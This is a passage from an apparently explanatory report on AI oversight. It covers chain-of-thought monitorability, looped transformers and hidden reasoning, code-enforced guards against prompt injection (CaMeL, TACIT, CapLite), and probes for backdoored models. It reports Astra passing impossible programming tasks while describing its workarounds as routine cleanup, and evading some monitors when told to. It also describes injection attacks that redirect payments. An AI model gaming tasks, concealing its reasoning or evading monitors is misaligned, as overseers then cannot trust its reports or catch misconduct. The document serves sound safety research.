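The surviving tokens could still be a private code. To check, the researchers generated answers to 800 prompts from real users and compared the surviving tokens with the final text. They counted a token as explained if it, or a token close to it in meaning, appeared in the final text within ten positions of its original place. With the 3% rule, more than 85% of tokens were explained even in the first rounds, so most of them seem to be guesses about the final text. With the eight-token rule, many were not, especially in later rounds. By then the model gives almost all the probability to one token, so the other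 seven have very little. Engels and colleagues think these are probably noise, but they cannot rule out that some carry reasoning.

This is good evidence that the lists are mostly readable, but the altered lists kept the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens. A network could in principle use small differences in those probabilities, such as "bank" at 61% rather than 60%, to store information that no reader would notice. The benchmarks also measure average performance, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the altered model fails on particular problems.

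Brown-Cohen's and Sheffield's groups used definitions to settle the status of blended words, and reached opposite answers. The DiffusionGemma test instead measures readability, but its results hold only for the weights the researchers tested. The formula for *s* ensures that every list is a blend of token representations, whatever the weights are, but not that a handful of tokens is enough or that they mean what they appear to mean. If Google retrained the model, 608,016 would still be a valid upper bound, but someone would have to repeat the experiments before relying on the 23,571 figure.

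### How researchers measure monitorability

Depth is supposed to indicate whether a person or program reading a model's output can tell what the model is doing. Researchers can also measure that directly. Both Google DeepMind and OpenAI use tests from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each test, one model does a task while a second model, the monitor, reads some of its output and answers a question about what it did. The testers know the right answer because of how they set up the task:

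- In an intervention test, they change the input, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the monitor should be able to tell that it did.
- In a process test, they choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as one that requires a particular theorem. The monitor should find signs of one of them.
- In an outcome-property test, they can check some fact about the result. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the automatic checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of it.

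The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that raises an alarm every time scores zero because it clears nothing.

Engels and colleagues ran the public tests on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 and found the two similarly monitorable. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes a model harder to monitor, so its design may have a slight advantage that the scores don't reflect. The researchers dropped five intervention tests because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change. They also dropped the only public outcome-property test because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, so none of the remaining tests measured whether actual misconduct could be caught.

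The answers in these tests also filled many canvases. Between canvases, the model passes on only finished text, like an ordinary transformer, so a monitor could follow the reasoning from one canvas to the next even if it could not follow what happened within each one. Nobody has yet measured how monitorable DiffusionGemma is on a problem it solves within one canvas, where its extra depth lies.

### Readable snapshots and readable reasoning

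Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if people understand the snapshots of its state between steps, and algorithmic transparency if they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how it reached its answer. The squeezing test is about variable transparency. Several small case studies suggest that DiffusionGemma has less algorithmic transparency than an ordinary model.

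In one test, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. An ordinary model that did this without a chain of thought would have to choose a number first. By the fourth round, DiffusionGemma had written the wrong answer, 9. Over the next three rounds it filled in the reasoning below it, then changed the answer to 8. The finished text shows the answer first, even though the model reached it through the calculation that follows.

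In another case, they asked for a sequence of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told the model to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. The 3 was necessary for the calculation, but a monitor could have seen it only in the intermediate drafts.

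Anyone who runs the model can see the drafts, and their order is informative. Reading them takes more work, though, because any token can change in any round. A monitor that received the likely tokens from every round would also cost more to run, because it would have to read much more text.

Engels and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other designs. The blending formula pushes the lists towards the representations of actual words, and other models may have no such step. A much larger canvas would let a model reason for longer inside one block. Extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only final results could also make the lists less readable. The researchers want developers to repeat these tests whenever they release a model that reasons partly in hidden states. They also call their argument "not airtight", since even an ordinary chain of thought can mislead its readers.

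### Recurrent depth and the Astra reports

Outsiders can check the study of DiffusionGemma because the model's weights are public, but they cannot do the same for GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built it using recurrent depth. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer.

A looped transformer sends each token's hidden state through some of its layers more than once before choosing the next token. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, has 22 layers and runs through them twice. This takes as many layer computations as a 44-layer model, but only 22 layers of weights have to be stored. The hidden state goes from the first pass to the second without becoming text, so the added computation isn't visible in the chain of thought.

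Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Information's source thought the technique would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking, although its report added that this was not necessarily a serious problem for Astra itself. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He was most worried that developers would keep adding loops until models did nearly all their reasoning in hidden states.

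*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to find out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

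Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors on the 2025 monitorability paper, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture. Some critics then withdrew part of their criticism. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", called the reply great news and urged companies to go no further in this direction.

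### The case that the alarm was overdone

The critics who changed their minds had good reason to, because looping a few layers is very different from letting a model think indefinitely in hidden states. Some of the coverage blurred this difference. A looped model can write a chain of thought like any other model, and Astra does, but Kahn described the final answer as a looped model's only readable output.

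A commentator who posts as xuan had argued from the start that researchers had known about looped transformers for years, and that a few loops do roughly the same thing as extra layers. Xuan said they would worry more if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 passes before each token. Rauno Arike's *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) reports a similar argument that monitoring a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder in principle than monitoring a 64-layer model that runs once. Arike suspects the looped model may even be slightly easier to monitor, because its two passes have to share weights.

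The argument is right about depth. Nobody raised an alarm when developers made models deeper by adding ordinary layers, and adding loops has about the same effect by Brown-Cohen's measure. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because adding ordinary layers means training a new and more expensive model, while a developer may be able to raise the number of loops in an existing one. Greenblatt compared the number of loops to a dial that happened to be set low.

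It is unclear how far developers could increase the number of loops. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, can use 64. But a literature summary that Arike got from an AI model, and mostly hadn't checked against the papers, suggests that larger looped models use fewer loops. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest so far, uses two. In some experiments, models became unpredictable when researchers ran them for more loops than in training. If this also holds for much larger models, developers may not be able to increase the number of loops very far.

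### What "within a factor of two" leaves open

Pachocki's statement limits how much looping could have harmed monitorability, but it still allows a large difference in depth between models. It places all of OpenAI's current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, so each could be anywhere from half to twice as deep as GPT-4. If GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, is half as deep and Astra is twice as deep, Astra is four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI has not given a depth figure for either model.

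It is also unclear whether he meant the depth for a single token or for a whole answer. The distinction hardly matters in an ordinary transformer, because information can only move up through the layers until the model writes a token. A looped model may not have this limit, depending on how it stores its earlier calculations.

A transformer saves some numbers from each layer for every token so that later tokens can look them up. Normally, a new token at layer 5 can look up only what earlier tokens saved at layer 5. Saving a separate set for every loop of a looped model takes a lot of memory, so Huginn's developers described a way to reuse storage slots. If a model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 saved. When the next token starts its own loop 1, it looks in that slot and finds the previous token's results from loop 6.

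Information can then move from a late loop back to an early one without becoming text. Each new token can continue the previous token's calculation and add about five loops to it. After 1,000 tokens, the calculation outside the text could be about 5,000 loops long, although no token went through more than ten. The model would still have to write 1,000 tokens, but they could be about anything.

The argument is sound for models that share storage in this way, and such models are an exception to the claim by Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning must pass through the text. Nobody has shown that Astra shares storage this way. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing storage between the model's two passes, but performance dropped, and they released a version with separate storage. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that it would be a dark day when a leading company trained a recurrent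 model at this scale, and that the day had not come. If Astra did share storage across loops, his statement and Pachocki's would both be seriously misleading. OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing how Astra stores its states.

### What Astra can do without writing

An outside tester who posted results on a discussion forum tried to measure Astra's unseen reasoning directly. The test gives a model starting values for a few variables, then a long list of instructions such as "subtract *d* from *b*". The model must immediately give the final value of one variable. The tester told the models not to reason in writing and checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. A model's score is the number of instructions at which it answers correctly half the time.

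Astra could follow lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as long as GPT-4. The tester later found that Astra could sometimes guess the result of a long, simple list without carrying out every step. On new lists designed to prevent this, all the models did worse, and Astra's lead shrank to about three times. One person did this work informally and could not test Anthropic's latest models because their safeguards blocked the requests. The test also cannot distinguish a deeper network from one that uses the same depth better.

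The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger gap on competition mathematics. It reports in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that, without written reasoning, Astra solved half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. This is an 8.6-fold increase from one model to the next. At the rate measured in *Think Fast*, which used a different mix of tasks, an increase of that size would have taken around three years. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. Mowshowitz had expected Astra's figure to be between five and nine minutes, based on the general improvement in models.

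Depth could explain a jump of this size even if Pachocki's statement is accurate. Arike reports that in the *Think Fast* experiments with open models, models with 1.3 times as many layers handled tasks twice as long. By that rule, an 8.6-fold increase would require only about 2.3 times as many layers, less than the fourfold difference the statement allows. The small networks that He and colleagues trained also improved more than proportionally with more layers. However, Arike is not very confident in the 1.3 figure and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

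Training could also explain it, since Astra may do more with each step, as earlier leading models seem to have done. The public evidence fits either explanation or a mixture of the two. A bound of "within a factor of two" would be reassuring if unseen reasoning grew in proportion to depth, but in these experiments it grew much faster. Geoffrey Irving, another of Korbak's co-authors, says the circuit complexity specialists he consulted told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low.

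### The fall in monitorability

On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the results of Guan's tests with three kinds of monitor: one that read only the chain of thought, one that saw only actions and outputs, and one that saw everything.

The monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most chain lengths. At a medium reasoning setting, it did worse on Astra in almost every test. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of the same, longer length.

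In a few tests, the content of Astra's chain was also less informative. On one set of health questions, a detail added by the testers changed Astra's answers, but its chain gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that detail. On impossible programming tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra tended to describe similar workarounds as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. AISI found that people could generally follow Astra's chains, but that Astra wrote in a more compressed style and used more phrases with no clear meaning.

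The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hints it had used. The monitor that saw everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse. When testers instructed Astra to misbehave unnoticed, it was better than Sol at controlling what its chain of thought revealed and at evading some monitors.

For the invoice assistant, the shorter reasoning chains would matter most in small decisions. A company might rely on a monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning before each payment. If a newer model can judge a bill without writing out its reasoning, the monitor can check only the payment. A payment made for a bad reason can look the same as an honest mistake.

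### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain why Astra has more control over its chain of thought. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning and correlated with the ability to do tasks without writing. Korbak concluded more broadly that a jump in intelligence caused the whole drop in monitorability, and that neither the architecture nor direct pressure on the chain of thought was responsible.

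The correlation doesn't rule out an indirect effect of the architecture. Extra loops let a network compute more before it writes anything. If that made written reasoning less necessary, and the model then learned to write less, looping would have contributed to the drop through the ability that OpenAI calls intelligence. To find out, OpenAI could train two smaller models the same way, one with loops and one without, and compare them on Guan's tests.

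Mowshowitz doubts that general improvement explains the whole decline, because the decline is much larger than earlier trends would suggest. He lists other possible causes, including the loops, accidental pressure on the chain during training, and training data that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor AI systems. He also points out that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst news if correct, because a company can remove loops from its next model or correct a training mistake, but no company wants to make its next model less capable.

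In both cases, depth was a poor predictor of how well a monitor would do. DiffusionGemma's strict depth was 28.6 times its counterpart's, but its monitorability was about the same. Astra's depth stayed within the range that Pachocki gave, but its monitorability fell substantially. The theory only limits what a network can work out before it writes, so these results do not refute it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that it needed to write down, as one would hope given the theory. However, the amount Astra needed to write down changed, and that amount depends largely on training rather than architecture.

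In a later essay, *An Alien Mind*, which Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He attributed this partly to models getting better at unseen reasoning, and partly to their mixing reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. OpenAI has promised not to let this ability decline past a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture. By 29 September, OpenAI had listed six sets of changes to the system card, but it did not describe any of them as adding that information.

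## Experiments with agents whose permissions are enforced by code

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less evidence when the model writes down less of that reasoning. A guard that checks the model's actions avoids this problem, because ordinary software can block an action regardless of the network's outputs or weights.

The list of permitted accounts is a very simple guard on the invoice assistant's bank connection. Since 2025, researchers have built more general guards for agents that read email, book travel and edit code, and have tested them with attacks. They have also measured how much useful work an agent can still do with these guards in place, which is sometimes less than half of what it did without them.

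### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes prompt injection to the model's lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data. The model can therefore treat a sentence in an email, a web page or a hotel review as an instruction from its user.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads, mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, or have a second model look for suspicious passages. These measures make successful attacks rarer, but success against known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences with attacks that adapted to them. Using a more capable model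 doesn't reliably help either. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, starts from the assumption that hidden text will sometimes mislead a model, and limits what can happen next.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

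Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works before adding a further check of their own. Suppose the user asks the invoice assistant to "pay this week's bills from the suppliers on my list":

1. A language model called the privileged model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For each supplier on the list, the program finds this week's bill, gets the amount due and pays it to the account on the list.
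2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs the amount due, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as a number.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from an email carries the email's tag.
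5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

The programmer Simon Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023. It stops hidden text from changing the plan, because the planning model never reads it. But an attacker can still change the data that the plan uses. If an email causes the quarantined model to report the wrong amount, the program will use that amount. The tags and policies deal with this problem.

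CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads cannot add a step to the program, and that no tool call runs unless it passes the policy. The text can still influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows. The trusted base includes the user's request, the interpreter, the tags on incoming data and the policies. The privileged model can make mistakes without bypassing a policy, but the company relies on it to write a program that does what the user asked. Nobody has proved the interpreter correct, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper listed its lack of formality as a limitation.

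### Which payments get through

How much protection the company gets depends on the policy it writes. One possible policy requires only that the account number come from the user's list. A stricter one, which Nikolaou and colleagues use as an example, requires that neither the recipient nor the amount come from untrusted text. The two policies would treat the assistant's payments as follows:

| Event | Policy on the account only | Policy on account and amount |
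|---|---|---|
| An email tells the assistant to pay a stranger | No payment | No payment |
| A badly written program takes the account number from a bill | Refuses | Refuses |
| A listed supplier sends a genuine bill | Pays | Refuses, or asks the user |
| Somebody sends a false bill in a listed supplier's name | Pays the supplier | Refuses, or asks the user |
| The quarantined model reads €100 as €1,000 | Pays €1,000 | Refuses, or asks the user |

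Under both policies, the payment claim holds, that the assistant never pays an account the user did not name, but the judgment claim does not. Under the looser policy, a false bill still leads to a payment, though the money goes to a real supplier, who might return it. Under the stricter policy, the assistant can hardly pay anything by itself, because nearly every amount arrives by email. The company could have the assistant ask the user each time, but a user who gets forty such questions a day may stop reading them.

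CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, so neither policy would catch a program that pays the same bill twice. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the whole program before it runs. A company can use it to require a manager's approval before any payment, on every path through the program. Their checker treats each loop as if it could run any number of times, which makes the check manageable but can make it reject safe programs.

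### AgentDojo and the price of protection

Most researchers in this field measure their defences with AgentDojo, which the paper of that name introduced. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank, with 97 ordinary tasks in total. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. To test attacks, the testers pair each task with each of the attacker's goals in the same setting. One such goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The first version of AgentDojo had 629 of these pairs.

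Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated bank or inbox to decide whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as a judge because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The best models of 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack.

The revised CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes CaMeL's results by setting. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high in its model roles, CaMeL completed between 63% and 81% of tasks, depending on the setting, and one attack in 963 succeeded. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

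Other researchers who ran CaMeL's code found larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while its own design completed 59. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open models, most of them small. It completed 24.9% of the ordinary tasks on average, compared with 59.4% for the same models without a defence. Both teams had to adapt the code and were promoting their own designs, so their figures may understate what CaMeL can do. The reported losses range from 7 percentage points to about 35, and much of that variation probably comes from how well the model writes programs.

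Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write a program to process data it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that an ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, whereas CaMeL's planner needs the exact format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include the format, so the paper adds it, as CaMeL's developers had done. It considers this a modest job, done once for each set of tools.

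### A type checker as the guard

CaMeL checks a program while it runs, whereas TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, checks it beforehand, using the type checker of Scala, an existing programming language. A type checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs in which values appear where they don't belong, such as a name where the program needs a number. TACIT extends this check to permissions.

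In computer security, a capability is a permission that a program holds as an object and cannot forge. A program can write to a file only if it has received the object for that file. An experimental feature of Scala records in each function's type which of these objects the function can reach. A function whose type lists none is pure, which means it can calculate a result but cannot send a message, write a file or otherwise affect the outside world.

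TACIT wraps confidential data in a container that accepts only pure functions. Suppose the invoice assistant needs to summarise a confidential supplier contract. The model writes a program that opens the contract and receives its text inside the container. The program can pass the container to a separate model that the company trusts, which returns a summary inside another container. If the program prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the model that wrote the program sees only "Classified(****)". If the program contains code to email the text, the compiler rejects the program and it never runs.

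Every program that passes the check is guaranteed to use only the permissions it received and not to send wrapped data to an unauthorised destination, including back to the model. Because the model can act only by submitting programs, this holds even if the model cooperates fully with an attacker, a case Odersky and colleagues explicitly allow for. The guarantee depends on trusting the Scala compiler, the library that controls files and networks, the software that runs the checked program and, if the company uses one, the trusted local model. Someone must also decide which data to wrap and which permissions to grant. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of the type system, but not yet for the restricted version of Scala that agents must use.

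This approach suits the payment claim. A company could give the program one payment object for each listed supplier and no way to create more. A model with a hidden aim could then pay the wrong supplier, but not anyone off the list. The goal claim would remain unproven, though being wrong about it would be less dangerous.

To test the system, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They ran 120 trials with hidden instructions in the project's files and 11 in which the user directly asked for secrets or tried to trick the agent into revealing them. With the containers, neither of the two models leaked anything. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 11. Sonnet resisted every hidden instruction and leaked secrets only to deceptive users, so training can also provide a good deal of protection,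 but how much varies by model.

The containers did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with them. Without them it completed 83.3%, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an attack. On a customer service test, three models did slightly better when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On software repair, the one model tested did slightly worse with Scala (41.7% compared with 43.3%).

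The results on AgentDojo were more mixed. This table gives the share of tasks completed:

| Setting | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 64.3% |

Odersky and colleagues describe these scores as comparable. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed far fewer workspace and Slack tasks. TACIT trades some completed work for a stronger guarantee about a hostile model.

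### CapLite and the trouble with small models

Many companies want to run a small model on their own computers. Xu and colleagues tested whether such models can write the programs and rules that these defences enforce. Of their 15 models, 13 had between 1.7 and 12 billion weights. They ran each defence on 929 attacked AgentDojo tasks per model, or 13,935 across all 15 models.

In three of the defences, the agent's own model writes rules or plans that determine which actions the software allows. The models often wrote bad ones. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, on 13 with IPIGuard and on 11 with DRIFT. Progent's rules were sometimes too loose and sometimes too strict. They let 676 attacks through and refused 25% to 77% of the changes that the agents tried to make during the attacked tasks.

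CaMeL's policies, which its developers had written by hand, were much more effective. Only 20 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model. But the models struggled to write programs that ran. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of the programs failed to run, and on one, Granite-4.2-8B, 68% failed because the model returned no code. A program that doesn't run can't do any harm, but it also can't complete the user's task. Across the 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's general ability and how often its programs or rules failed.

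Their own design, CapLite, takes these decisions away from the model. Fixed rules sort the tools by name and description into those that only look things up and those that change something. A planning step uses only the user's request to commit to a list of changes, with blanks for details that need looking up. The agent can then make up to ten lookups, but the software blocks any that would open a web address not in the user's request. Before each change, ordinary code checks that each argument determining whom or what the change affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address, exactly matches something in the user's request. If the right value appears only in an email, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

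The guarantee has two parts:

- The changes that CapLite carries out are the ones on the original list, in the original order, though it may stop before the end.
- Every argument that determines whom or what a change affects appears in the user's request, or the user has confirmed it.

For this to hold, the company must trust the user's request, the tools and their documentation, and CapLite's code, but it does not have to trust any model. The guarantee does not cover dates, the text of messages or the agent's final answer, which hidden text can still influence. It also applies to each argument separately. If a user asks the assistant to pay €420 to one supplier and €4,200 to another, a confused model could swap the amounts without breaking either rule.

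None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. This count excludes 20 combinations in which the attacker only wanted a certain sentence in the agent's final answer, because CapLite does not defend against that. If the trials were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 1 in 4,600, but they are far from independent because they repeat the same tasks and attacks on different models. The argument from the design is a better reason for confidence, because it covers attacks nobody has tried. The trials mainly check that the code does what its developers intended.

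CapLite completed only 28.1% of the ordinary tasks, less than half of what the same models completed without a defence. It was about as useful as CaMeL and processed less than a fifth as much text. Xu and colleagues traced 43% of the failures to a wrong or incomplete list of changes. Requests for confirmation accounted for only 8%, even though the testers never answered them and counted each as a failure. Much of the loss therefore comes from small models planning badly before they have seen any data, and better planners might recover some of it.

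The researchers also tested eight of the models with parts of the design removed. Without the final check, the models completed 5.6 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the planner could add changes after reading the data, the gain was about two points and 53 attacks succeeded.

### When the policy is wrong

All three guarantees are only as good as the rules behind them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a CaMeL email policy that requires the subject line and message to be trusted but places no requirement on the recipient. The policy therefore lets the program use a recipient address taken from an untrusted email. The address in the example is correct, but the policy would also have accepted an attacker's address.

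A proof can expose some mistakes of this kind. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys hidden instructions. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the imaginary one. Dongol used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove or disprove this for 25 small example agents.

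Two of the examples differ only in what the user approves. In one, the user approves sending a message, and a hidden instruction can cause private data to be sent under that approval. In the other, the user approves the exact message, so nothing else can be sent. Even then, an attacker who can measure when the message arrives may learn something about the private data. A manager at the invoice company should likewise approve "€420 to this account" rather than just "a payment".

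These proofs cover only information leaks, not attacks that make an agent do something harmful without revealing anything, such as paying a false bill. They also take the plan as given. Dongol notes that a guard refusing everything would pass the test, so someone has to check separately whether the agent can still do its job.

Writing good policies becomes harder as a company adds tools. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that a business with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody has reviewed as a whole. They suggest checking low-risk actions lightly and keeping the strictest rules for actions like bank transfers. CapLite avoids hand-written policies, but its rules depend on accurate documentation. If a payment tool's description made it look like a search, CapLite could treat it as one. On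 AgentDojo, its rules classified all 74 tools correctly.

The company can write its policy for the payment claim in a line or two and check it by reading it. Broader policies are harder to write because harm is hard to define, a problem that also limits proofs about the physical world.

### Permitted actions that do harm

A guard of this kind limits which actions the model can take, but the model still chooses among them. Odersky and colleagues list wrong answers among the things TACIT does not prevent. The one attack that succeeded against it on AgentDojo used a permitted action. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted, but it also quoted the hotel's reviews, one of which recommended a different hotel. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, so the type checker had nothing to reject.

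Xu and colleagues saw the same with CapLite, which repeated an attacker's sentence in its final answer. Tallam and Miller argue that CaMeL should check what it tells the user as well as what it does, since a person may act on a misleading summary. If the invoice assistant falsely said that a supplier had changed banks, the user could edit the list of accounts, and the guard would then approve the payment.

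Information can also leak in ways that the rules don't cover. An outsider who can see how long a program runs or how many harmless requests it makes may infer something about the data it is processing. Odersky and colleagues leave such leaks out of their guarantee, and Tallam and Miller list several ways to reduce them in CaMeL.

The guarantees still hold, since they never covered these cases. But the company also needs evidence about the model's judgment, because an assistant that favours one supplier could overpay that supplier for years without breaking a rule.

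### Work that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL and CapLite both fix the plan before the agent reads anything. That works for a request like "send Bob the meeting time", but users often want the agent to find out what needs doing. In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, for example, the payee and the amount are in the bill, so a rule against taking them from untrusted files prevents the agent from paying it without help.

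*StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan and sometimes follow useful instructions from other people. For example, a supplier's email might say which reference number to put on a payment. An agent that ignored all instructions in emails would do worse at these tasks. Dongol's proofs exclude agents whose model chooses every action as it goes along, because there is no fixed plan to compare them with.

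Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to them. The plan can be fixed in advance, but the agent has to look at the screen to find out where to click, and a misleading page can make it click in the wrong place. The researchers added checks by other models, which raised the amount of text processed to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent. Narrow checks missed some attacks, while broader ones also flagged harmless pages. With these checks, protection depends on how well a model recognises deception, which CaMeL was meant to avoid.

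For open-ended work, a company can let an agent make its own plan and limit only its permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tried this with agents that repair software. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model uses the user's request and the file names to propose which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it. When the main agent hands part of the work to another agent, it can pass on only some of those permissions. For example, the agent that runs the tests cannot edit the program, even if instructions hidden in the test results tell it to.

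In 75 attacked runs with this system, the agents carried out the attacker's action 3 times, compared with 33 to 47 times under three other arrangements, two of which had a single set of rules for all agents. The agents completed 68 of the 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the other arrangements, so they lost little useful work. But the guarantee is weaker, because an agent can still misuse any permission it has. Bouras and colleagues note that a permitted command may also run untrusted code from the project, and they recommend confining the agents' processes at the operating-system level as well.

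## Experiments on inspecting networks and on shaping them in training

If the invoice assistant has learned to favour one supplier, limits on its tools won't reveal the preference, because it is in the network's weights. Some researchers look for such faults inside trained networks. Others change the training to make the network easier to read or to keep it from learning something dangerous.

### Reading a finished network

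The tool that requires the fewest resources is a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a network to predict some fact about what the network is doing. Researchers collect examples of two cases, such as honest and dishonest answers, record the network's internal activity on each, and fit the probe to tell them apart. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for the 2024 models that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave a certain year. Given one case with this trigger active and one without, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time.

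The probes detected the trigger but didn't remove it. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew there was something to detect. An aim that a network learned by accident might produce a much weaker signal.

A probe detects only a property that researchers have chosen to look for. To find properties they did not anticipate, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity inside the first as a short list of active features. Ideally, each feature matches something people recognise, such as a chemical or a tone of voice. Researchers have extracted millions of features this way, including some from models with billions of weights. They can also trace how features affect one another and draw a circuit, a map of the part of a network that produces a behaviour.

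The autoencoder only imitates the network and can produce nearly the same numbers by a different calculation, so researchers who find no circuit for deception in the autoencoder can't conclude that the network has none. Barez and colleagues add that a feature with a sensible label may have no effect on the network's answer.

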